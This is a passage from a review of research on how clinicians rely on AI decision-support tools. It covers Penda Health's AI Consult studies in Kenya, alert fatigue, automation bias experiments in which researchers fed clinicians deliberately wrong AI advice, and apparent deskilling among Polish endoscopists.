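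In interviews, seven staff members recalled initial scepticism and fear, including fear that the software would replace them. They said that training, help from colleagues and improvements to the tool had changed their minds. That is plausible, but Penda was promoting the tool throughout, so the logs don't show whether use rose because clinicians grew familiar with it or because they were encouraged to use it. The logs also did not identify individual clinicians, so the rise from 4% to 47% could mean that more people started using the tool or that early users opened it more often.

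Many clinicians still bypassed the tool when they felt sure of a case. Obong'o and colleagues see this as a weakness of any tool that waits for a request, since a clinician who is confidently wrong won't ask. It also makes the tool's ratings hard to interpret. Users gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 31% of responses, and clinicians who saw no need for the tool rated nothing.

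*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this first version of the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on its feedback even when it was correct and practical.

### Penda Health: acting on the alerts

From January 2025, Penda's clinicians no longer had to ask for the AI's advice. A new version ran in the background and checked the notes each time the clinician finished an important field. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but she could leave her decision unchanged. This design largely settled whether clinicians would use the tool, but not whether they would follow its advice.

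Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the new version in about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave access to half the clinicians in each clinic, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without it. The software ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. The first month was an induction period with initial training only.

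Penda tracked what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check still produced a red alert. During the induction month, this rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who didn't. Clinicians were often clicking past them. From 1 March, Penda appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach others, showed each clinician her own rate and how it ranked among her peers, and praised those who did well. The figures then moved apart:

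| Share of visits | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Alert unresolved, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
| Alert unresolved, clinicians without it | 35–40% | 40% |
| Red alert at the first check, clinicians with the tool | 45% | 35% |
| Red alert at the first check, clinicians without it | 45–50% | 45–50% |

The fall in first-check alerts suggests that clinicians learned from the tool, because they were avoiding problems before it flagged them. In the formula, *p*₁ shrinks as a clinician's own first answer improves. The alerts then have less to correct, although patients still benefit from what the clinician has learned. Some clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

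Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The reductions they found were mostly larger in the main period than in the induction month:

| Type of error | Reduction in induction month (95% interval) | Reduction in main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
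| Diagnosis | 6.4% (–5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (–3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

February's data alone would have suggested that the tool did little for treatment. The effect estimate for March and April was three times as large, with broadly the same software and the same clinicians. The change is uncertain, though, because a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce gaps this wide between the two periods about 7% of the time for treatment and 18% for diagnosis.

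We also can't attribute the improvement to exposure alone. During the induction month, Penda changed when alerts fired and rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average, after staff who sat in on consultations found it too slow to be useful. Coaching and rankings came next. A group of clinicians who had the tool but no coaching would have shown how much of the improvement comes with practice.

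The average again covers groups of clinicians who behaved differently. At the start, the most responsive tenth left alerts unresolved in 20% of visits or fewer, and by the end they left almost none unresolved. Among the least responsive tenth, the rate rose towards the end, despite the coaching. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out this study. OpenAI paid for it and makes the model the tool uses. The physicians' ratings are a useful check, but the physicians judged written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

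### Penda Health: the randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a separate trial that began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025, four days after that study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. Michigan Public (2026) covered the trial for a general audience and described a *p*₁ case in which the clinician switched. A clinician named Njeri referred a child to a specialist after the tool double-checked her work. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

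The trial did not establish a benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from an error. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but its interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08 and so included no effect. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, a very large effect. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the records better in the group with the tool, with 1.71 times the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan.

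The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the response justified in 284 cases. Because the panel rated the advice lower in only 82 cases, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice it thought sound. More than a year after Penda first introduced the tool, the main problem was under-reliance.

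Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions. Those conditions resemble the induction month more than the coached weeks that followed, and they acknowledge that uneven engagement may have weakened the effect on patients. Other explanations are that treatment failure was rare in both groups, Penda's clinics already audited their care, and officers working in the same building could pass on what they had learned. Some officers in the control group had probably used an earlier version, since the first one had been available across the network for most of 2024. They would have kept what they learned from it after losing access.

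### Is early scepticism general?

Penda's clinicians started out wary and used the tool more each season, while the fetal-age participants started out comfortable and became less so. The direction of the early change therefore varies, and several conditions seem to affect it.

One factor is how sure clinicians are of their own judgment on the task. The dermatologists, who were doing their everyday work, barely moved toward the model's answer. The sonographers moved most of the way to it on a task they had not trained for. At Penda, confident clinicians skipped the tool, and some opened it only for complex or unclear cases. The studies differed in tasks, software and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern is consistent with people asking for help when they feel they need it.

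How sick the patient is also matters, at least for trust. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at one US health system. For stable patients, 75% said they would trust AI, compared with 47% for patients who were getting worse and 44% for the critically ill. Most respondents had never used AI in their clinical work, and the scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers describe what clinicians expect of a new tool. Clinicians may trust a critical care tool less at first than one for routine checks.

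Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, found a similar difference among 420 US family doctors and internists who read about a hypothetical AI tool. Those who imagined prescribing a drug with its help trusted it less than those who imagined making a referral. Doctors with earlier exposure to AI were more likely to say the tool improved their care and confidence in the decision, but they were no more likely to trust it or to want it in their practice.

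That finding is weaker evidence about exposure than it appears. Kim and colleagues counted doctors as exposed if they had used any AI in research or practice, or merely considered themselves familiar with it. They also surveyed each doctor only once, so they can't rule out that doctors who already liked AI were the ones who sought it out. The answers date from 2023 and January 2024, before many doctors had worked with tools like AI Consult.

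Years of clinical practice have an inconsistent effect. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI slightly less, yet those with more than five years' experience gained about as much accuracy as those with less. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and concluded that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, though the studies' results conflicted. They also found that clinicians' existing attitudes affected whether they accepted advice, and that explanations could raise trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

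None of these studies measured *s*₁ and *s*₂ in the same clinicians month by month, so none can show whether clinicians became more discerning or just more deferential. Penda's unresolved-alert rate comes closest, but it counts every ignored red alert as a failure, including the few that clinicians were right to ignore. The trial's panel has already judged whether each of 1,000 alerts was sound. Sorting those judgments by how long each officer had used the tool would show whether officers became better at choosing which alerts to follow, or only more willing to follow them.

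## Habituation, complacency and automation bias, and whether they grow with use

A clinician's reliance can drift away from the appropriate level in two directions. She may stop responding to a tool's prompts, including the correct ones, or she may stop questioning its output, including the errors. Researchers use three terms for these changes, and the simplest way to separate them is by what the clinician does:

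- Habituation makes her ignore prompts, because her response weakens as a prompt repeats.
- Complacency makes her check less, because the system is usually right.
- Automation bias makes her accept errors. She follows wrong advice, or misses what the system did not flag, because she trusts it.

Habituation lowers reliance, while complacency and automation bias raise it.

### A sepsis alert and a scan reader

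Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals run software that warns staff when a patient's readings suggest it. Suppose the software on one ward raises 100 alerts a month, 10 of them for patients who have sepsis. A nurse goes to the bedside for 90 alerts in her first month. By her sixth month she goes for 30 and closes the rest unread, which is habituation. If she closes them without regard to the patient, about seven of the ten patients with sepsis lose the benefit of the alert, but she may miss very few if she has learned to spot false alarms from the patient's record.

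A low response rate alone does not establish habituation, because clinicians must also have responded more at the start. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* set out to test whether intensive care staff would acknowledge severe sepsis alerts faster through the electronic record than by text page, but staff acknowledged too few of the alerts in the record to answer the question. Some clinicians mentioned alert fatigue, the popular name for a declining response to too many alerts. The researchers also heard, however, that junior doctors had little interest in the software, and people who never took up a tool have not become habituated to it.

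The same sepsis software could also make the nurse complacent. She might check less often on patients who have triggered no alert because she trusts the software to flag any sepsis. If an alert fires for a patient she has just examined and thinks is only dehydrated, and she asks for antibiotics anyway, she is showing automation bias. One nurse could show habituation, complacency and automation bias in a single shift, so the terms describe responses to a tool and can't be used to classify tools.

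False alarms make habituation the most likely of the three. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track pulse, breathing and similar signs, included 48 studies that examined alerts, and the effects were mostly negative in 30 of them. Several studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to ignored alarms, and nurses in some hospitals switched the alarms off.

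When scan-reading software is nearly always right, a radiologist has little reason to ignore its marks, but she may look less carefully at the areas it leaves unmarked. Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart here. If she misses a tumour that the software also missed, she may never have looked at that spot (complacency), or she may have seen something and dismissed it because the software had not marked it (automation bias). She can also be complacent without making an error if the software is right.

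Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three Swedish breast radiologists read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that scored each examination. With the tool, they caught 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had caught. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Both figures moved towards the tool's own, which were 69% and 96%.

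The average reading time also fell, from 21 to 13 seconds. This fits complacency, but reading time doesn't show where a radiologist looked. Some of the lost cancers look more like automation bias, because the radiologists were most likely to drop their suspicions when the signs were subtle. In one of the two reading positions, they changed from suspicious to normal in 29% of cases with distorted tissue but only 8% of those with calcium deposits. The session with AI always came second, however, so some of the changes may reflect a second reading of difficult images.

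### Responses to the same alert over months

Habituation is the easiest of the three to study over time because electronic health records (EHRs) log every prompt and response. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. When a patient seemed to qualify for a particular clinical trial, an alert prompted the physician to refer them.

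At first the physicians responded to about half of the clinical trial alerts. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period and was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that the periods were two weeks long, that the rate settled towards the end, and that it fell faster among community physicians than among those at universities. A two-week period fits the figures better than a one-week period, because 18 falls of 2.7% would take 50% down to about 31%, close to the 35% that the physicians reached, whereas 36 falls would take it to 19%.

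The physicians' responsiveness fell by roughly a third over eight months, slowly enough that a study of the first four weeks would have detected hardly any of the decline. Physicians may have stopped noticing the alert, or they may have run out of suitable patients who had not already declined the trial. No group of physicians first received the alert in week 30, so Embi and Leonard could not compare new users with physicians who had been receiving it for months at the same stage of the trial.

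In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue. The first, which they call desensitisation and which matches habituation as defined above, is that clinicians respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it before. The second, cognitive overload, is that clinicians receive so many alerts, many of them useless, that they can't pick out the important ones. A hospital could counter habituation by changing an alert's appearance or retiring it, while overload calls for fewer and better alerts.

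The study used the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

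The data fitted the overload explanation well, with clinicians 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the same year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats for that patient. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw.

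These comparisons are mostly between clinicians, so they show that those who received more reminders accepted fewer, but not that any one clinician's acceptance fell. Ancker and colleagues tested for such a fall using six reminders that were introduced during the study and stayed in use for at least six months. Among 46 clinicians, acceptance of only one reminder peaked early and then dropped. This reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, who may have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

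Embi and Leonard therefore found habituation, while Ancker and colleagues did not. The prompts differed, and a reminder about a patient's own care gives a doctor more reason to act than a request to recruit for research. The New York clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year each. They may have learned to skim reminders long before a new one appeared, which would have left their response little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Clinicians bring habits formed with earlier alerts to a new AI alert, so exposure to a single tool can be a poor measure of habituation.

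Clinicians who answer few alerts may also be responding sensibly to how rarely past alerts were useful. Ancker and colleagues point to probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as acting on it has proved useful. A nurse who matched her response to the sepsis software above would answer one alert in ten. Unless she could tell which alerts were real, she would reach only one in ten of the flagged patients who had sepsis. Better alerts should raise the response rate, and some evidence suggests that they do. At a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before staff removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards.

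### Why practice may not restore checking

The main account of complacency comes from research on automation in general. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems, and proposed that attention links complacency to automation bias. When a person has to do tasks by hand while monitoring an automated system, both compete for her attention, and she monitors the system less because it seems to manage without her. An endoscopist is in this position when she steers the instrument, cleans the lens and watches the lining while software marks polyps. A radiologist with a single film and no queue has less competing for her attention.

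If this account is right, clinicians should be more complacent in a busy clinic than in a quiet laboratory, which is a reason to doubt reassuring results from unhurried experiments. But the account may be incomplete. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have also observed automation bias in people with only one task, and that the difficulty of verifying a system's output may matter too.

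Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not remove it. Complacency therefore differs from the skills in a learning curve, which improve with repetition. One likely reason is that people practicing with a reliable system see almost no errors to learn from. In a review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley list a system's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

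Clinicians have an incentive to check a tool less when it is rarely wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case in 500 and checking it properly takes 30 seconds. The clinician then spends a little over four hours checking for each error she catches. If the error would cause a minor delay, she may be right to check less. If it would mean a missed cancer, the four hours may be well spent, but she won't learn that from her daily work, since she will go months without finding an error.

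A first visible failure ought to change this. How much it should change depends on when it happens. A simple rule for estimating an error rate from experience is

estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) / (cases seen + 2)

After ten correct cases, a clinician following this rule would estimate the tool's error rate at about 8%, and an error in the eleventh case would raise her estimate to 15%. After 500 correct cases, she would estimate 0.2%, and an error in the next case would raise that only to 0.4%. The same mistake could make a new user wary but barely affect someone who has used the tool for a year. Clinicians may react more strongly than the rule implies, especially if a patient was harmed.

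In an experiment reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants work repeatedly with automation that functioned correctly until its first failure, which was either wrong advice or missing advice. Wickens and colleagues treat the response to wrong advice as automation bias and the response to missing advice as complacency. A clinician may never find out about a lesion that she and the tool both missed, so missing advice gives her little reason to trust the tool less.

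### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The best-known evidence of automation bias in radiology comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

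| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they don't measure how much harm a real tool would do. They come from comparing mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so differences in how hard the images were to read could explain part of them. *Augmentation or erosion* also cautions that the simulated system's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, a gap of 60 points on 30% of images lowers overall accuracy by 18 points. With a tool that was wrong 2% of the time, the same gap would lower it by 1.2 points.

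An experiment on ear infections shows how much the difficulty of the images can matter. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish family doctors, trainees and medical students. Participants classified each as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities they believed came from an AI. The researchers had invented the probabilities and, for three photographs, gave the wrong diagnosis the highest probability.

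In the study by Hedman and colleagues, overall accuracy rose from 64% in the first round to 75% in the second. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell from 41% to 25%, a drop of 16 points. The second-round gap between photographs with right advice (83%) and wrong advice (25%) was much larger, at 58 points, partly because the three photographs were harder from the start.

That is still a serious effect. Participants had classified these three photographs correctly 322 times without help, and in 174 of those cases (54%) they switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. By comparison, the dermatologists in the previous section abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 14% of the time. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell from 56% to 36%. Students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%. Any of these figures could be quite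 different with another set of photographs, since there were only three.

Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI model with real errors. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate. For half the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells.

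In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been right without AI moved to the wrong side of the threshold, in agreement with the model. In 29 others, a pathologist moved to the right side after seeing the model's correct estimate. By this measure, the model's advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected, even though estimates were on average closer to the truth with AI. Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, since pathologists' estimates vary from one fortnight to the next and the study had no second round without AI to measure that variation.

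These reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 of 280 readings in each condition). Under time pressure, however, the resulting estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. The pathologists also gave the model's estimate more weight when hurried (0.54 compared with 0.48, where 1 means adopting it completely). That is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that competing demands on attention increase dependence on automation. The effect was small, and a ten-second timer is a crude imitation of a long list of waiting cases.

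### When the software withholds its advice

One proposed remedy, selective prediction, hides AI predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it in an online experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients, described in writing, who had been admitted with severe breathing problems. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all of an AI model's predictions or to see them with the wrong ones replaced by a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

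The results below cover only the decisions for which the model was wrong, or which the hiding method had picked out as risky:

| Treatment decisions | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions ended the unnecessary treatment that the model's errors had caused, but clinicians still left out needed treatment as often as if they had seen the wrong predictions. They seem to have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. This is direct evidence that automation bias can make clinicians miss what a system has not flagged, and it came from clinicians who had used the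 tool for only a few minutes.

Jabbour and colleagues also compared clinicians who had used a clinical decision support tool in their practice with those who had not, one of the few comparisons that bear on exposure. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points among the 181 who had never used one and by 9 points among the 78 who had. When the model withheld its wrong predictions, those who had used a tool regained all the accuracy they had lost, and the others regained 3 points.

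If automation bias grew with use, we'd expect the opposite. But the comparison is weak. Jabbour and colleagues neither designed the experiment to detect differences between subgroups nor tested those differences for significance. The experienced group contained more men, older people and doctors, any of which could explain the result. A single yes-or-no question about past use also can't distinguish a month of use from ten years, and the tools these clinicians had used may have had little in common with the one in the experiment.

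Professional experience, as distinct from time spent using a tool, gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners but were still substantially affected by it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the marks. Very experienced readers rated it normal in 19 of 30 readings either way. We can infer little from this about how a year with one tool changes a radiologist who was already experienced when she started.

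### From scepticism to habit to over-reliance

Clinicians are often said to start out sceptical of AI, get into the habit of using it, and eventually over-rely on it. Each step is plausible, and if all three occurred, an early study would observe clinicians when they were most cautious.

Users do not always start out sceptical. The dermatologists in the previous section did, but the sonographers did not, and Hedman's participants gave up more than half of their correct answers on the misleading photographs in their first session. Over-reliance can therefore begin on the first day, and new users may be least cautious before they have seen the tool fail.

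The second step, from scepticism to habit, has better support if habit means only frequent use, which grew at Penda. But repetition can equally teach clinicians to disregard a tool, as seems to have happened with the physicians Embi and Leonard followed. Clinicians probably learn to dismiss prompts when most are irrelevant, and to stop checking output when nearly all of it is right.

The third step requires evidence that clinicians accept more errors as they gain exposure. In the net-change formula, *s*₂, the rate at which a clinician gives up a right answer for wrong advice, would have to rise. Most experiments on automation bias can't show this, because they last one session or a few:

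| Experiment | Cases each clinician read with AI | Effect of wrong advice on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 | 20–46% correct, compared with about 80% when the advice was right |
| Hedman and colleagues | 21 | 41% to 25% on the same photographs |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 20 | about 7% of all readings went from right to wrong |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 6 | 62% to 50% |

Even 50 mammograms would take one of the Thai radiologists, who read about 31 films a day, less than two days. These experiments show that automation bias exists and can appear almost at once. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions meant to build trust, as months of using a reliable tool might. But every radiologist received them, so we can't tell whether they made anyone more willing to accept the errors that followed.

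The studies that do cover months, such as those by Embi and Leonard, Ancker and colleagues, and the Penda researchers, mostly measured whether clinicians used a tool or responded to its prompts. The first two did not record whether clinicians accepted errors. In Penda's randomised trial, the main problem was still under-reliance. That counts against a general drift towards over-reliance, but a tool that interrupts clinicians with alerts is not a fair test of one that reads scans without interrupting them.

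The missing measurement is hard to make because a good tool makes few errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 600 scans a month with software that is wrong on 2% of them, so she sees 12 errors. If she accepts three, the 95% confidence interval for her true acceptance rate runs from about 0% to 50%, too wide to detect even a doubling. Fifty such radiologists would see 600 errors a month. If they behaved alike, the interval would shrink to about 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, narrow enough to show a gradual rise over a year.

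Someone would also have to find out which of the 30,000 scans the software got wrong. In cancer screening, national and regional registries can provide much of this information after a delay. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues classified their mammograms by checking which women appeared in a regional cancer registry within two years of screening. A screening programme that stored the software's output and the radiologist's decision for every examination could check them against a registry in the same way. It could then plot the share of the software's errors that each radiologist accepted against the number of scans she had read with it.

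## Deskilling: how clinicians perform when the AI is switched off

Automation bias and complacency affect a clinician's work while the AI tool is running, but she may also work differently once it is off. Unaided performance is how well she does the task without the tool, and deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by using it.

An endoscopist who misses an adenoma because the software didn't mark it shows automation bias. If the software is off the next day and she misses an adenoma she would have found before she ever used it, she shows deskilling. A doctor can show either without the other. She might accept the software's errors every day and still search as well as ever without it, or catch all its errors and still have become slower to notice things unprompted.

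Two kinds of change fit this definition. She may have lost some of her ability to recognise flat, pale adenomas because the software has been recognising them for her, or she may still have that ability but search less thoroughly because she is used to having help. Losing the ability probably takes months or years, and regaining it probably takes practice, whereas a change in habit could appear within weeks and disappear as soon as she realises she is working without the software.

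### What a study of deskilling needs

Unaided performance can fall for reasons unrelated to the tool. A clinic may take on more patients, or patients with fewer adenomas to find. To show that the tool is responsible, researchers need

- a measure of unaided performance before the clinicians start using the tool, and another afterwards;
- comparable patients at both times;
- a group of similar clinicians who never used the tool, measured over the same period.

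The never-exposed group shows what would have happened anyway. Suppose that the ADR of doctors who used a tool falls from 30% to 24% without it, while the ADR of doctors who never had the tool falls from 30% to 27%. Whatever lowered the second group's rate probably lowered the first group's too, so

deskilling = (30 – 24) – (30 – 27) = 3 percentage points

Without the never-exposed doctors as a comparison, researchers would report twice as much deskilling as there was. If instead the never-exposed doctors had improved by three points and the exposed doctors' rate had stayed the same, researchers looking only at the exposed doctors would miss three points of deskilling.

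### Four Polish centres

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which looked back at records from four Polish endoscopy centres that had joined a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Each centre installed ENDO-AID, Olympus's CADe system, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The schedule also applied to patients outside the screening trial, who had come because of symptoms or for follow-up, and the study examined their diagnostic colonoscopies.

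The study compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the AI was installed with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Before the AI was installed, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, changed the result little (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, which came out before the final paper, gives a slightly lower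 rate for the AI-off days, 22.1%.

The doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous lesions. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more abnormal under the microscope, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before installation and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These lesions are rare, so the study could have been too small to detect a modest change, but the fall in detection was probably mostly in small adenomas.

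The fall was also uneven. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres where they had been highest before installation (39.7% and 29.4%), and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the women and the men had each kept their earlier rate, about 40 more patients would have had an adenoma found, about 26 of them patients of the five women.

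Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors with low rates had less room to fall. They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell furthest at the best centres. It explains the fall in the overall average less well, because nobody chose those three months for their high rate.

### What else changed in Poland

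Differences in the patients' age and sex are unlikely to explain the whole fall in detection. Patients seen on AI-off days after installation were slightly younger than those seen before it (median 59 compared with 62), which would lower detection. Doctors in this study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to produce a six-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points, far more than the medians suggest. The later group also included more men (45.4% compared with 38.0%), which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas.

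The recorded differences therefore can't explain much of the fall, but the records were incomplete, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. In the critical appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) concludes that some confounding probably remains after the adjustments. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial's random schedule covered all the patients on AI-off days.

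The number of procedures changed much more than the patients' age or sex. The four centres did 795 of these diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload could have left the doctors hurried or tired. But the doctors may have been doing a similar number of colonoscopies overall, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for diagnostic patients on their waiting lists.

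All four centres installed the software within three weeks of one another, and the screening programme stopped a few weeks later. The study therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of the suspension or anything else that changed in Polish endoscopy that winter. If one centre had waited until the following autumn to install the software, its unaided detection rate over the winter would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

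Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which would have helped to separate these explanations. This is the time a doctor spends inspecting the lining while pulling the instrument back out, and doctors who hurry this stage tend to find less. Shorter withdrawals only on days when the AI was off would have pointed to a change in the doctors' habits, while shorter withdrawals on all days would have pointed to a busier clinic.

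Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months. The exposure figures support him. The analysis included 734 AI-assisted procedures, about 39 per doctor, and the doctors did some more among the excluded first cases. They also did almost half of the later procedures without AI, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain a drop in detection. If using AI did lower their detection, a changed habit is more plausible than a lost ability.

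Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to such systems become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when polyp-detection software was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment followed doctors who had used a tool for months and then worked without it.

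### The letters and the reply

The journal published several letters about the Polish study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that the fall reflects "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a lesion. In their view this is harmful only if hospitals let the remaining human skills decay. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the AI off.

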